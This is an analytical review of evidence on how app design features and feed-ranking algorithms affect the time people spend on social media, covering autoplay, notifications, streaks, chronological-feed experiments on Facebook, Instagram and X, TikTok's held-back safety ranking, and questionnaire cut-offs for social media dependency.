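An app's design can affect the cue that starts a session, the effort of continuing, the places where a user might stop, and the reward for staying or returning. Most of the design features involved also change what the ranking system can learn.

| Feature | What it changes | What it gives the ranking system |
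|---|---|---|
| Endless scrolling | No page end at which to stop | More items shown, so more responses in the log |
| Autoplay | No effort to continue | Viewing time for items nobody chose |
| Short full-screen video | A new reward every few seconds | A separate response to each video |
| Notifications | A cue from outside the app | A record of what brings each user back |
| Like counts | A social reward for posting | More posts to rank |
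| Streaks | A loss for missing a day | New responses every day |

Endless scrolling loads more posts before the user reaches the bottom. A traditional list of search results gets a little worse with each page, and the user must click a button to see the next one. A ranked feed can use responses to one batch of posts to choose the next, so the quality need not fall as the user scrolls. No large public experiment appears to have compared an endless feed with the same feed split into pages, although a company could easily run one. The belief that endless scrolling lengthens sessions therefore rests mostly on reasoning and users' accounts.

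The evidence on short full-screen video has the same gap. Because only one video is on screen at a time, the system can detect which one the user is watching and when they lose interest. An hour of 20-second videos gives it 180 such responses, compared with one or two from an hour of television drama. Researchers cannot easily separate the effect of the format from that of the ranking it makes possible. In a laboratory experiment by Francesco Chiossi and colleagues (2023), *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions*, 60 people did a task that required them to remember to do something, with a break partway through. Those who spent the break on TikTok did worse at remembering afterwards, while those who used Twitter, watched YouTube or rested did not. People who forget their plans in this way may also forget that they meant to stop scrolling, but the experiment did not measure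 how long anyone would have stayed.

### Autoplay

Autoplay has been tested most directly, though on Netflix rather than a social feed. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) reports on 76 regular Netflix users in the United States. Half of them, chosen at random, turned off autoplay, which starts the next episode after five seconds, and the other half left it on. After 10 to 17 days, all of them requested their viewing records from Netflix and gave them to the researchers, who compared viewing during the study with the previous six months.

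Before the experiment, participants watched about 50 minutes of Netflix a day. Both groups watched more during it, possibly because the study reminded them of Netflix, but the increase was 21 minutes a day smaller in the group without autoplay. That group's sessions were also 17.6 minutes shorter. Their pauses between episodes grew by only about 24 seconds, and the time between sessions did not clearly change. Autoplay seems to have affected when people stopped watching rather than when they started.

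The effect is surprisingly large for such a small change. Suppose every episode lasts 30 minutes and the viewer decides after each one whether to watch another. An average session of 56 minutes then implies a 46 per cent chance of continuing. To shorten the average to 38 minutes, pressing a button would have to halve that chance, to 22 per cent.

A larger trial may well find a smaller effect. With 38 people in each group, a few people behaving unusually during the study could shift the average a lot. To judge what was normal, the researchers compared the study period with 164 earlier 11-day stretches, but these began one day apart and overlapped heavily. Six months contain only about 16 separate stretches of that length. Participants also knew which setting they had, and those who had switched autoplay off may have guessed what the researchers expected.

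The experiment also shows that people can feel in control despite such effects. Beforehand, 95 per cent of participants agreed that they controlled how long they spent on Netflix. All the participants had autoplay on, although 62 per cent said they did not like content to play automatically. Many may not have known that they could turn it off.

It is uncertain how far the result applies to feeds. Netflix's autoplay usually plays the next episode of a series the viewer has chosen, while YouTube's plays whatever its software recommends. TikTok users still have to swipe, so autoplay there removes the decision to start each video. On all three services, videos that start by themselves add to recorded viewing time without the user having asked for them.

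### Notifications

Facebook ranks notifications much as it ranks posts. According to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, the software predicts how likely a person is to want a notification and how likely they are to open the app after receiving it. Its signals include which kinds of notification they have tapped before and how long they have been away.

Notifications increase use. In *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) analysed experiments on millions of Twitter users in which a randomly chosen group never received notifications picked by an algorithm, such as one saying that several people had liked someone's tweet. Users who could receive these notifications spent more time on Twitter, as did users who could receive emails picked by an algorithm. The paper does not give the increase in minutes.

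The study does show that a comparison without random assignment can mislead. Between 1 and 10 per cent of users opted out of notifications, and they spent more time on Twitter than those who did not. Comparing only these two groups would have suggested that notifications reduce use. Adjusting for account age, followers and ten other characteristics did not correct the error.

Sending fewer notifications can increase use in the long run. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Facebook sent some users only the notifications it judged relevant and followed them for more than a year. At first these users spent less time on Facebook than the comparison group, but after a year they spent more. If Facebook had stopped the test after two weeks, which is about as long as most companies run theirs, it would have rejected a change that increased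 use. Such reversals appear to be rare, and the size of an effect changes more often than its direction. When Pinterest added badges, the small alerts on an app's icon, the number of daily users rose by 7 per cent, but the gain later shrank to 2.5 per cent.

One reason to send fewer notifications is that many people would have opened the app anyway. Suppose one user has a 95 per cent chance of opening Instagram today with a notification and 94 per cent without, while another has a 20 per cent chance with one and 10 per cent without. A system that predicts taps notifies the first user and gains almost nothing, whereas one that predicts the difference a notification makes notifies the second. Meta (2022) reported that Instagram switched to predicting this difference and sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) describes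 a live test at Twitter in which a policy trained with reinforcement learning sent significantly fewer notifications and users opened a much larger share of them.

As a result, users get fewer notifications, but the remaining ones go to people who would otherwise not have opened the app, including some who were trying to avoid it.

Users can also change when notifications arrive. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, tested this on 237 Android users in India, most of them in full- or part-time work. For two weeks, an app delivered each person's notifications either as usual, once an hour, three times a day or never. People who got three batches a day felt more attentive, in a better mood and more in control of their phones than those who got notifications as usual. People who got none had few of these benefits and felt more anxious and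 more afraid of missing something. The trial covered every app on the phone, and the researchers excluded nearly a third of those who began it because they answered too few surveys.

Delivering notifications in three batches a day makes them more predictable, but it also reduces interruptions. Either change could have helped, so the benefit doesn't clearly support the slot-machine account. Feeling more in control also doesn't necessarily mean using the phone less. In a preregistered trial with 205 people, a week without push notifications changed neither how often people checked their phones nor how long they used them, according to the phones' own records. Participants felt that checking had become less of a habit, but they worried more about missing out. A trial of this size could miss effects that would be detectable among Twitter's millions of users, but the result also fits the idea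 that people who have checked their phones for years no longer need a notification to prompt them.

The interruptions themselves take up little time. A notification disrupts concentration for about seven seconds, according to an experiment reported in *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications* (Dolan, 2026). At sixty notifications a day, that adds up to seven minutes, and a single notification that leads to a long visit could easily take up more time than that.

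### Like counts and streaks

The experiments on likes varied how many likes people received, but an app can also hide the count. Instagram began hiding like counts from some users in 2019, though people could still see the likes on their own posts, which are the ones that would reinforce posting. According to internal slides that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, the company saw no change in overall measures of well-being. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said the same year that hiding the counts had changed people's feelings and their use of the app less than the company had expected. Instagram made hiding them optional. It has not published the full results, so outsiders cannot check whether some groups, such as teenagers who post a lot, responded differently.

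A streak counts how many days in a row someone has done something. On Snapchat, two friends keep a streak going by sending each other pictures every day, and an hourglass warns them when it is about to end. Missing a day resets the count to zero, so they have more to lose as the streak gets longer, even if the pictures are uninteresting. Taking a break is harder for either friend because it would end the streak for both.

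No public experiment appears to have randomly removed streaks for some users of a social feed. The best substitute comes from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, which removed its streak counters without warning in 2016. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2021) found that long streaks then became less common and that programmers worked less at weekends. They also had fewer days with exactly one contribution, the minimum needed to keep a streak alive. The study only compared behaviour before and after the change, and programmers may respond to streaks differently from teenagers sending pictures. Still, the fall in single-contribution days is hard to explain unless some programmers had been contributing only to keep their streaks alive.

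### Pauses and time limits

Some tools restore the effort or the stopping point that an app has removed. The app one sec makes the user wait and take a breath before a chosen app opens, then asks whether they still want to open it. David Grüning, Frederik Riedel and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen (2023) followed 280 of its users for six weeks in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*. In 36 per cent of cases, people closed the app they had been about to open. By the sixth week, they also tried to open it 37 per cent less often than in the first. Together, these figures imply that they then opened it fewer than half as many times as they had tried to in the first week (0.63 × 0.64 ≈ 0.40).

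If people often turn back when asked, many of their visits must have begun without much thought, as you would expect of a habit. But these people had installed the tool because they wanted to cut down, and there was no comparison group without it. In a separate online experiment with 500 people, the researchers tested the parts of the pause one at a time, and the offer to turn back worked best.

Since 2023, TikTok has set a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18, who must enter a passcode to keep watching after that. National Public Radio reported in 2024, from badly redacted passages of a Kentucky court filing, that average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107 in TikTok's tests of the tool. The limit evidently does not stop many people, since average use stayed well above 60 minutes.

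Limits can do much more when users choose them. In an experiment described in *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave about 2,000 American adults an app for tracking their phone use. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set daily limits on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and other apps, starting the next day. Over twelve weeks, this group used those apps 22 minutes a day less, a fall of about 16 per cent. Part of the difference from TikTok's result must come from the people, since adults who join a study of phone use are not typical teenagers. But timing also differs. TikTok's prompt appears while someone is watching and can be dismissed in seconds, whereas people set these limits the day before, when they are not watching anything and, in Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, system 2 is making the decision.

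### A loop between the user and the feed

Reinforcement, habit and interface design could lengthen use even if the feed were not personalised. Ge and colleagues propose that in short video these factors combine with the ranking in a loop, called the Reinforcement–Narrowing–Shift framework. Videos are easy to keep watching and some are good, which reinforces watching. If the user keeps responding in the same ways, and the ranking favours engagement over variety, the feed narrows. Watching familiar videos takes little effort, so the user may lose track of time. She may also get used to their emotional tone and respond only to stronger versions of it, while boredom or bedtime becomes a cue for opening the app. More watching then gives the system more of the same responses.

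In the researchers' example, a man opens an app to find cooking tutorials and at first also sees travel, humour and news. He rewatches flashy cooking clips late at night, and the feed fills up with them. Eventually he opens the app every night to cope with tiredness and misjudges how long he spends on it. At any point, a search for something else, a change of shift or boredom with food videos could break the loop.

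The framework is a hypothesis assembled from separate findings, and no study has observed the whole loop. Many of the underlying studies measured people only once, so they cannot show whether a narrow feed came before or after a loss of control. One of the better studies followed new users of a large short-video platform for a year and supports only part of the framework. Their viewing became more uniform, but more accurate personalisation did not necessarily make the narrowing worse, and the users' own narrow tastes were an important factor.

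The researchers set out nine predictions, and the most distinctive is that a narrowing feed should foretell later trouble even among people with the same total use and the same initial vulnerability. To test it, researchers could collect samples of people's feeds at least three times, ask them at each opening how long they mean to stay, and compare that with the phone's log. They could measure variety by entropy, which is highest when topics have equal shares:

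entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Each p is one topic's share of the feed. A feed split evenly among four topics has an entropy of 2 bits. If cooking takes 70 per cent and the other three topics 10 per cent each, the entropy falls to about 1.36 bits. The framework would be hard to defend if feeds did not narrow with repeated use, or if accounting for narrowing did not improve predictions based on vulnerability and time spent.

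Even a positive result could arise because loneliness or poor sleep had caused both the narrow feed and the loss of control. A stronger test would be to mix unfamiliar topics into the feeds of randomly chosen people and measure whether they became better at stopping when they meant to. The added videos would have to be as appealing as those they replaced, since people would also leave a duller feed sooner. More variety may not shorten use, however. When YouTube diversified its home page recommendations, the number of daily viewers rose, and Sigerson and colleagues note that the effect grew over more than four months.

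## Do ranking changes alter how long people stay?

Autoplay, notifications and habit would keep people on an app to some extent regardless of the order of posts. Measuring the effect of ranking therefore requires A/B tests that compare how long people stay under different rankings. Companies run these tests constantly but publish little about them. Outside researchers have run only a few, one with Meta's help and the others by paying people to change a setting or install a browser extension.

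### Taking the ranking away on Facebook and Instagram

The largest of these experiments ran around the 2020 American presidential election. Andrew Guess and colleagues describe it in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). Meta gave a random share of consenting users a chronological feed and left the others with its ordinary ranking. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram from October to December, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023). Because Meta made the change itself, it applied on phones as well as computers.

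People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram than people with the ordinary ranking. The research news site Scimex reported that people with the ordinary ranking spent 73 per cent more time per day on Facebook than the average American who used it at least once a month, while people with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more. The equivalent figures for Instagram were 107 and 84 per cent. The chronological feed cut time on Facebook by about 21 per cent (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79) and time on Instagram by about 11 per cent (1.84 ÷ 2.07 ≈ 0.89). For someone who spent 40 minutes a day on Facebook, that would be a drop to about 32 minutes.

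These effects are far larger than most in the engineers' papers. YouTube, Kuaishou and Pinterest mostly reported gains of less than 1 per cent, but each came from one improvement to a system that already ranked posts well, whereas Guess and colleagues removed the whole ranking system. The percentages also show that the participants were unusually heavy users, so the effect on a typical user could differ.

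The chronological feed changed the mix of posts as well as their order. On both platforms, participants saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though Facebook users saw fewer uncivil ones. *What can we learn from the first studies of Facebook's and Instagram's role in the election*, a commentary in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, argues that the comparison was unfair because people join groups and follow pages knowing that ranking will hide most of the posts. If a feed sorts all those posts by date, whoever posts most often takes up the most space. In the commentary's view, users liked the result less and therefore left sooner.

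The 21 per cent drop in time spent on Facebook is consistent with two explanations. Ranking may have been keeping people there longer than they wanted, or the chronological feed may simply have been a poor product that people used less.

A worse feed does not always shorten use, however. In 2021 the journalist Alex Kantrowitz reported on an internal test from February 2018, in which Facebook turned off ranking for 0.05 per cent of its users. Those users hid 50 per cent more posts, but they also spent more time scrolling, apparently in search of something interesting, and saw more ads. Both results could be right if people search harder at first and give up later. Facebook's test of fewer notifications found the opposite pattern, with less use at first and more after a year.

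### Turning X's ranking on as well as off

The participants in Meta's experiment were used to a ranked feed, so it could show only what happens when ranking stops. On X, researchers could also test what happens when ranking starts, because in 2023 users could choose between the ranked "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly chosen tab. The study lasted about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed it. Before it began, 76 per cent of participants used the ranked tab and 24 per cent used the chronological one.

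The researchers worked without X's cooperation and had no log of minutes, so they asked people how they had used the app. Among those who started on the chronological tab, 82 per cent of the people who moved to the ranked feed said they used X no less than before, compared with 77 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. An index of engagement based on the survey answers was 0.14 standard deviations higher in the group that moved, a difference that would take a user from the middle of a group of 100 to about 56th place from the bottom.

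Turning ranking off had less effect. Among people who started on the ranked feed, 79 per cent of those who moved to the chronological feed used X at least as much as before, compared with just over 80 per cent of those who stayed. The engagement index fell by 0.06 standard deviations. Both differences could be due to chance.

These data are too noisy to show that turning ranking on changes engagement more than turning it off does. The two effects on the index differ in size by 0.085 standard deviations, only about 1.3 times the standard error of that difference. The two groups also differed from the start, as people who had chosen the chronological tab were older and better educated and used X more often.

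In the experiment, people who moved to the ranked feed began following more accounts that it had shown them, especially conservative political activists, and these accounts stay in the chronological feed after someone turns ranking off. The "unranked" feed in Meta's experiment also drew on friends, groups and pages that participants had collected over years of using a ranked feed. Experiments that turn ranking off may therefore underestimate how much time it added.

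Switching tabs also changes which posts are available. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. Entertainment accounts supplied 52 per cent of posts in the ranked feed and 42 per cent in the chronological feed, while news organisations supplied 11 per cent and 27 per cent respectively. Any effect on use could therefore come from adding popular posts from accounts users don't follow, rather than from putting posts in a better order.

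The result may also depend on the period. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a simulation of switching from a ranked to a chronological feed, repeated for many separate months. The model treated people as followers of any leading account they had retweeted the month before. In about a third of the months, the chronological feed increased engagement. The simulation is much weaker evidence than an experiment and did not measure time spent, but it is a reason not to generalise from one summer on X.

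### Ranking for something else

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternatives to engagement-based ranking on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 American election. Unlike a chronological feed, these alternatives still ranked posts, but by different criteria. Three came from a competition among researchers, and the organisers chose the other two. The rankings were mainly meant to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans and to inform people better, and none was meant to reduce the time people spent on the platforms.

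The 9,386 participants installed a Chrome extension on their computers. When they opened a feed, the extension fetched the first posts, usually about 50, and sent the text to the researchers' server, which returned a new list. For the comparison group, the server returned the posts unchanged after the same delay, so a slower page could not explain any difference between the groups. Every minute, the extension recorded whether the user had one of the three sites open on screen.

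The ranking called Uprank Bridging moved posts up if software judged them to be compassionate, curious, respectful or well reasoned, among other qualities. A second version, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, also moved hostile posts down:

score = constructive qualities − ½ × manipulative qualities − ½ × toxicity

Manipulative qualities include fearmongering and moral outrage, and toxicity includes insults and threats. Both versions moved the average post by about 30 per cent of the list's length, or 15 places out of 50.

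The other three brought in new posts. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that went against party stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat. Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable. Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, which made up at most 15 per cent of what a person saw in a day.

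Stray and colleagues report that, with all five rankings taken together, people spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Participants averaged, on their computers, only 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3.0 on X, so time fell by 7 per cent on Facebook and 11 per cent on Reddit and rose by 11 per cent on X.

The headline figures may describe only two of the five rankings, because the paper gives the same three numbers, to within about a thousandth of a minute, for the two bridging rankings alone. The separate results for the five rankings are a safer guide. They average −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X.

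The table shows them alongside the other two experiments. A dagger marks differences that are not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

| Experiment | Platform and length | Change | Effect on time or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, about 23,000 people | Facebook, three months, 2020 | Ranked to chronological | −21% |
| Guess and colleagues, about 21,000 people | Instagram, three months, 2020 | Ranked to chronological | −11% |
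| Gauthier and colleagues, 1,206 people | X, seven weeks, 2023 | Chronological to ranked | No minutes; 5 points more said they used X no less than before |
| Gauthier and colleagues, 3,759 people | X, seven weeks, 2023 | Ranked to chronological | No minutes; 2 points fewer said so† |
| Stray and colleagues, 9,386 people in all | Facebook, X and Reddit on computers, six months, 2024–25 | Uprank Bridging | Facebook −0.30†, X +0.15†, Reddit −0.19† minutes a day |
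| Same | Same | Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Facebook −0.37, X +0.48, Reddit −0.22 |
| Same | Same | Challenging Stereotypes | Facebook −0.46, X +0.36, Reddit −0.14† |
| Same | Same | Add News | Facebook −0.38, X +0.19†, Reddit −0.04† |
| Same | Same | Diverse Approval | Facebook +0.06†, X −0.51, Reddit +0.01† |

Four of the five rankings lowered time on Facebook and raised it on X, although some of these differences are uncertain. The largest rise on X was about 16 per cent. The fifth ranking, Diverse Approval, cut time on X by about 17 per cent and had no clear effect on the other two sites. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in its post announcing the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, that it does not know why the platforms differed.

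In one check, the researchers left out everyone who had used X before the experiment, and the fall in time on Facebook almost disappeared. Some people who used both sites may have moved time from Facebook to X. If so, Facebook's own posts had less to do with the fall than it seems. But the check was not designed to test this, and X users differ from non-users in many other ways.

A company's chosen feed is not necessarily the one that keeps people longest, though many assume it is. Outsiders working mainly from the text of about 50 posts found two rankings that clearly increased use of X, which should not have been possible if X's own ranking already held people for as long as any ranking could. X may be optimising for something other than time spent, such as replies or return visits, or its ranking may suit phones better than computers.

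Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, the economists who later hid Facebook's ads, got a less encouraging result in an earlier experiment. When they hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, people spent less time on the sites. Removing a post is a stronger measure than moving it down the feed, which might explain part of the difference. Twitter also changed a lot between the two experiments.

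### What companies have measured themselves

Companies can run much better tests than these because they control the feed on every device and log every minute. Most of the tests they publish compare two versions of engagement-based ranking, so they show the effect of an improvement rather than of engagement-based ranking as a whole. Twitter was better placed to measure the whole effect because from 2016 it kept a random group of nearly two million daily users on a chronological feed. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues used this group in a 2022 paper to study which political posts the ranking amplified, but they did not report how much longer people with the ranked feed stayed.

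In 2021 TikTok changed its ranking so that users would be less likely to see the same harmful subjects repeatedly, but it kept about 10 per cent of American users, some 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes these details from a Bloomberg report on a confidential internal review, which TikTok wrote in March 2023 and a court had sealed. The test came to light only through a leaked document and a lawsuit. Engineers call this kind of test a backtest, in which they launch a change for most users and hold back a random group to measure what the change did.

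The group that TikTok held back from the newer ranking included a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. The reviewers examined more than 7,500 videos that he had seen in his last two weeks and found that 73 per cent had themes such as sadness or personal struggles, and that about 10 per cent broke TikTok's rules. They wrote that the company's measures against repeated content "did not take effect on this user by design" (quoted in Reddick, 2026, *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*). The review cannot establish what he would have watched with the newer ranking, or what would have happened to him.

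Reports differ slightly on what TikTok wanted to measure. Stanciuc writes that it was "stickiness", which usually means the share of monthly users who open an app on a given day. Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026), which carries a later Bloomberg article, says the aim was to find out whether the change reduced time on the platform. Time could fall without any change in stickiness if people visited just as often but left sooner.

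New York's attorney general, Letitia James, also alleges in a lawsuit against TikTok that the company repeatedly gave thousands of users, including teenagers and children, a version of its Algo Refresh tool that did nothing, while they believed it had reset their recommendations. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports the claim from a version of the complaint that a court unsealed in October 2026. TikTok allegedly compared these users with others who had the working tool, to see how long each group stayed and how advertising revenue changed. An employee who worked on digital well-being allegedly objected in an internal chat that the tool was meant to give users control and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that".

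The alleged design makes statistical sense. People who ask for a reset differ from people who do not, just as Twitter users who opted out of notifications differed from those who kept them. To isolate the tool's effect, a company has to compare people who all asked for it. But the company could have done this openly by telling some of them that the tool was not yet available, although their reaction to the refusal would then have been part of the measured difference.

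TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. In a court filing, it confirmed that its tests may leave part of its traffic with "the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for those users. It said in a statement that, like most companies, it regularly tests new products and features to understand how they work. When Bloomberg asked about the internal review, TikTok said it continues to invest heavily in safety and removes content that breaks its rules.

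None of these accounts gives an effect size for either test, so outsiders do not know whether the safer ranking reduced the time people spent, increased it or made no difference. The company's interest in the answer suggests it thought use might fall, but that is not evidence that use fell.

TikTok itself could have measured even a tiny effect. Suppose that daily use varies between people with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, and that the company compared 15 million people on the old version with 135 million on the new one. The standard error of the difference would be:

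60 × √(1/15,000,000 + 1/135,000,000) ≈ 0.016 minutes, or about one second a day

By holding back 15 million people, the company could have detected a difference of about two seconds in average daily use. With 150,000 people, it could still have detected a difference of about 18 seconds, or 0.3 per cent of a daily average of 100 minutes. The smaller group would have been enough to show whether the change substantially reduced the time people spent, although a company that cares about differences of 0.1 per cent, or about small groups of users, has a reason to hold back more people.

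### What the experiments miss

A chronological feed changes the pool of posts, their order and their quality all at once. Testing one is a fair way to learn what would happen if a company sorted posts by date, as some lawmakers have proposed, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding engagement. To do that, researchers would need to rank the same pool of posts equally well for both groups, using engagement as the goal for one and something else for the other. The two bridging rankings come closest because they only reordered posts, but they relied on a few text classifiers, which can't rank as well as a system trained on years of each user's behaviour.

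Browser extensions also miss most social media use. About half of the participants in the ranking challenge said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, while the extension recorded around nine minutes on the three sites. The self-reports rely on memory and include other services, but phones must account for much of the gap. Participants still saw the usual ranking on their phones, so the new one had less chance to affect them. They could also have switched to their phones when the feed on the computer became less appealing, which the extension would have recorded as less time on social media.

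People who spend less time on one app may spend more on another. Guess and colleagues tracked other apps for some of their participants, and those with the chronological Instagram feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. The 11 per cent fall in time on Instagram therefore does not mean that total screen time fell by 11 per cent. A parent worried about sleep needs to know the change in total screen time, although the change on Instagram matters most to a company worried about revenue. Someone who spends four fewer minutes on Instagram and three more on TikTok has reduced their screen time by only one minute.

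None of these experiments followed people for as long as habits last. Stray and colleagues cite research suggesting that users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking, so a seven-week experiment would be too short and a six-month one long enough. Kuaishou's retention policy showed most of its effect between the 80th and 100th day. But old habits can outlast the rewards that formed them, so even a test lasting months may understate the effect ranking has had over a decade.

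The most informative experiment would give new users either a ranked or an unranked feed from their first day and follow them for a year or more. No public study appears to have done this. Gauthier and colleagues came closest by turning ranking on for people with unranked feeds, but those people were already experienced users and had chosen to avoid ranking.

These experiments also changed the feed for only a small number of people. Smitha Milli and colleagues point out in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that such tests leave out how ranking changes what people post. If Facebook dropped its ranking for everyone, users would have less reason to provoke comments and more reason to post every hour, and people could stay for more or less time than they did in the experiment. If everyone spent less time on Facebook, there would also be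 fewer friends' posts to come back to, and use could fall further.

Finally, Gauthier and colleagues note that a platform can change the ranking of its ordinary feed, the basis for comparison, during a study without telling the researchers. Meta made emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the 2020 election, while its own experiment was running. The 21 per cent is therefore the gap between a chronological feed and Facebook's ranking as it stood in those unusual months.

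### How large the effect is

The size of the effect depends on how much of the ranking changes. Removing ranking cut time spent by about a fifth on Facebook and a tenth on Instagram, among people who used these platforms more than most. On X, turning ranking on probably increased use, but nobody has published the change in minutes. Changing what the ranking rewards raised or lowered time on a single site by up to about 17 per cent, which on a computer was half a minute a day or less. A single refinement to an established system usually adds less than 1 per cent.

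The large effect of removing ranking could have built up from many refinements of this size. In Meta's experiment, people stayed on ranked Facebook 26 per cent longer than on the chronological version (1.73 ÷ 1.37 ≈ 1.26). About 120 refinements that each added 0.2 per cent would compound to that difference (1.002¹²⁰ ≈ 1.27), if their effects did not overlap or fade.

There is good evidence that Meta's feed ranking in 2020 kept people on its platforms longer than a chronological feed would have. There is much weaker evidence that this was because the ranking aimed for engagement. A ranking with another goal, built with the same data and skill, might keep people on just as long because it would also leave out dull posts. On X, two rankings designed to reduce hostility kept people on longer.

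## How is dependency measured, and how common is it?

The ranking experiments measured minutes of use, not loss of control. In dependency questionnaires, people report on control, craving and harm. A few researchers have instead offered people money or tools to cut down their use and recorded what they did.

### Six questions and a total

The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, which the psychologist Cecilie Schou Andreassen and colleagues adapted from an earlier scale for Facebook, is among the most widely used questionnaires. It follows Mark Griffiths's theory that all addictions share six components, and has one question for each. People say how often they had each experience in the past year, from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often), so totals run from 6 to 30. Maya and Tom, two invented users, might answer like this:

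| Component | How often in the past year you... | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | spent a lot of time thinking about social media | 5 | 3 |
| Tolerance | felt an urge to use it more and more | 5 | 3 |
| Mood modification | used it to forget personal problems | 5 | 3 |
| Relapse | tried to cut down and failed | 2 | 4 |
| Withdrawal | became restless when you could not use it | 2 | 4 |
| Conflict | used it so much that work or studies suffered | 2 | 4 |
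| Total | | 21 | 21 |

Both score 21, but only Tom often fails to cut down and often finds that his work suffers. Maya may just be very keen on social media. Their totals match because a high number on one line offsets a low number on another, as in a feed's scoring formula.

### Two cut-offs

Whether a score of 21 signals a problem depends on the cut-off. In *Problematic Social Media Use*, Bányai, Zsila and colleagues (2017) proposed 19. They used a nationally representative survey of 5,961 Hungarian pupils, most of them about 16. They statistically sorted the pupils into groups with similar answers, and three groups fitted the data best. They called the highest-scoring group, 4.5 per cent of the pupils, "at risk", and then looked for the cut-off that best identified its members. A cut-off of 19 identified 83 per cent of them, and 73 per cent of the pupils it flagged belonged to the group.

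No clinician examined these pupils. The cut-off reproduces a grouping that the researchers had built from the same six answers, so its accuracy is weak evidence of whether anyone had a disorder. Bányai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that their method is still better than choosing a cut-off arbitrarily.

Luo, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Determination the cut-off point for the Bergen social media addiction (BSMAS)*, compared scores on the scale with psychiatrists' diagnoses. They gave the scale to 252 adolescents at centres for internet addiction in the Chinese city of Yingtan. Two psychiatrists then interviewed the adolescents without knowing their scores. The psychiatrists used nine criteria for gaming disorder, reworded for social media, and diagnosed a disorder in the 28 adolescents who met at least five. A cut-off of 24 matched these diagnoses best, identifying 27 of the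 28 and wrongly flagging two others. A cut-off of 19 identified all 28 but wrongly flagged 36 others.

Their score of 21 therefore puts Maya and Tom at risk under the Hungarian cut-off but below the threshold for a disorder under the Chinese one. The studies' published tables show that about 30 of the roughly 39 Hungarian pupils who scored 21 belonged to the at-risk group, while the psychiatrists diagnosed none of the nine Chinese adolescents with that score.

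The higher cut-off has better evidence, but it is still limited. It is based on 28 diagnoses in a sample that was 88 per cent male and drawn entirely from treatment centres, and the psychiatrists had to use criteria for gaming disorder.

Other studies use different rules. *Prevalence and factors associated with social media addiction among undergraduate students*, a study in the Indian state of Kerala, calls a score of 19 or more "addiction" and 24 or more "disorder". *Problematic social media use, digital health literacy, and psychological distress*, a Saudi study, uses a cutoff of 18. *Social media addiction in five major mental disorders* uses scores on individual questions instead of the total, requiring at least 3 on four of the six questions, or on all six under a stricter version. Tom meets both versions of this rule and Maya meets neither.

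Some critics would drop the questions about salience (thinking about social media often) and tolerance (wanting more of it). *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* makes this objection. People with a new hobby or relationship also think about it often and want more of it. Luo and colleagues surveyed 21,735 pupils in ordinary schools and found that about 10 per cent scored high on salience and tolerance but much lower on other questions, including those about mood and relapse.

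Even a good questionnaire produces many false alarms when a condition is rare. Bányai and colleagues cite a test that detects 80.5 per cent of true cases and clears 82.4 per cent of everyone else. Suppose 1,000 people take it and 21 have the condition. The test flags 17 of the 21, but also 172 of the 979 who don't have it, so only about 9 per cent of those it flags have the condition. A survey that counted everyone flagged as a case would put prevalence at 19 per cent instead of the true 2.1 per cent.

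### What counts as a diagnosis

The World Health Organization (WHO) recognises gaming disorder in the eleventh revision of its *International Classification of Diseases*. The diagnosis requires that a person has lost control over gaming, gives it priority over other activities and continues despite harm, normally for at least a year. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5, lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study, as *Validation of the english assessment of criteria for specific internet-use disorders (ACSID-11)* explains. Neither manual has an official diagnosis for problematic social media use, according to *Beyond problematic social media use and the brain*.

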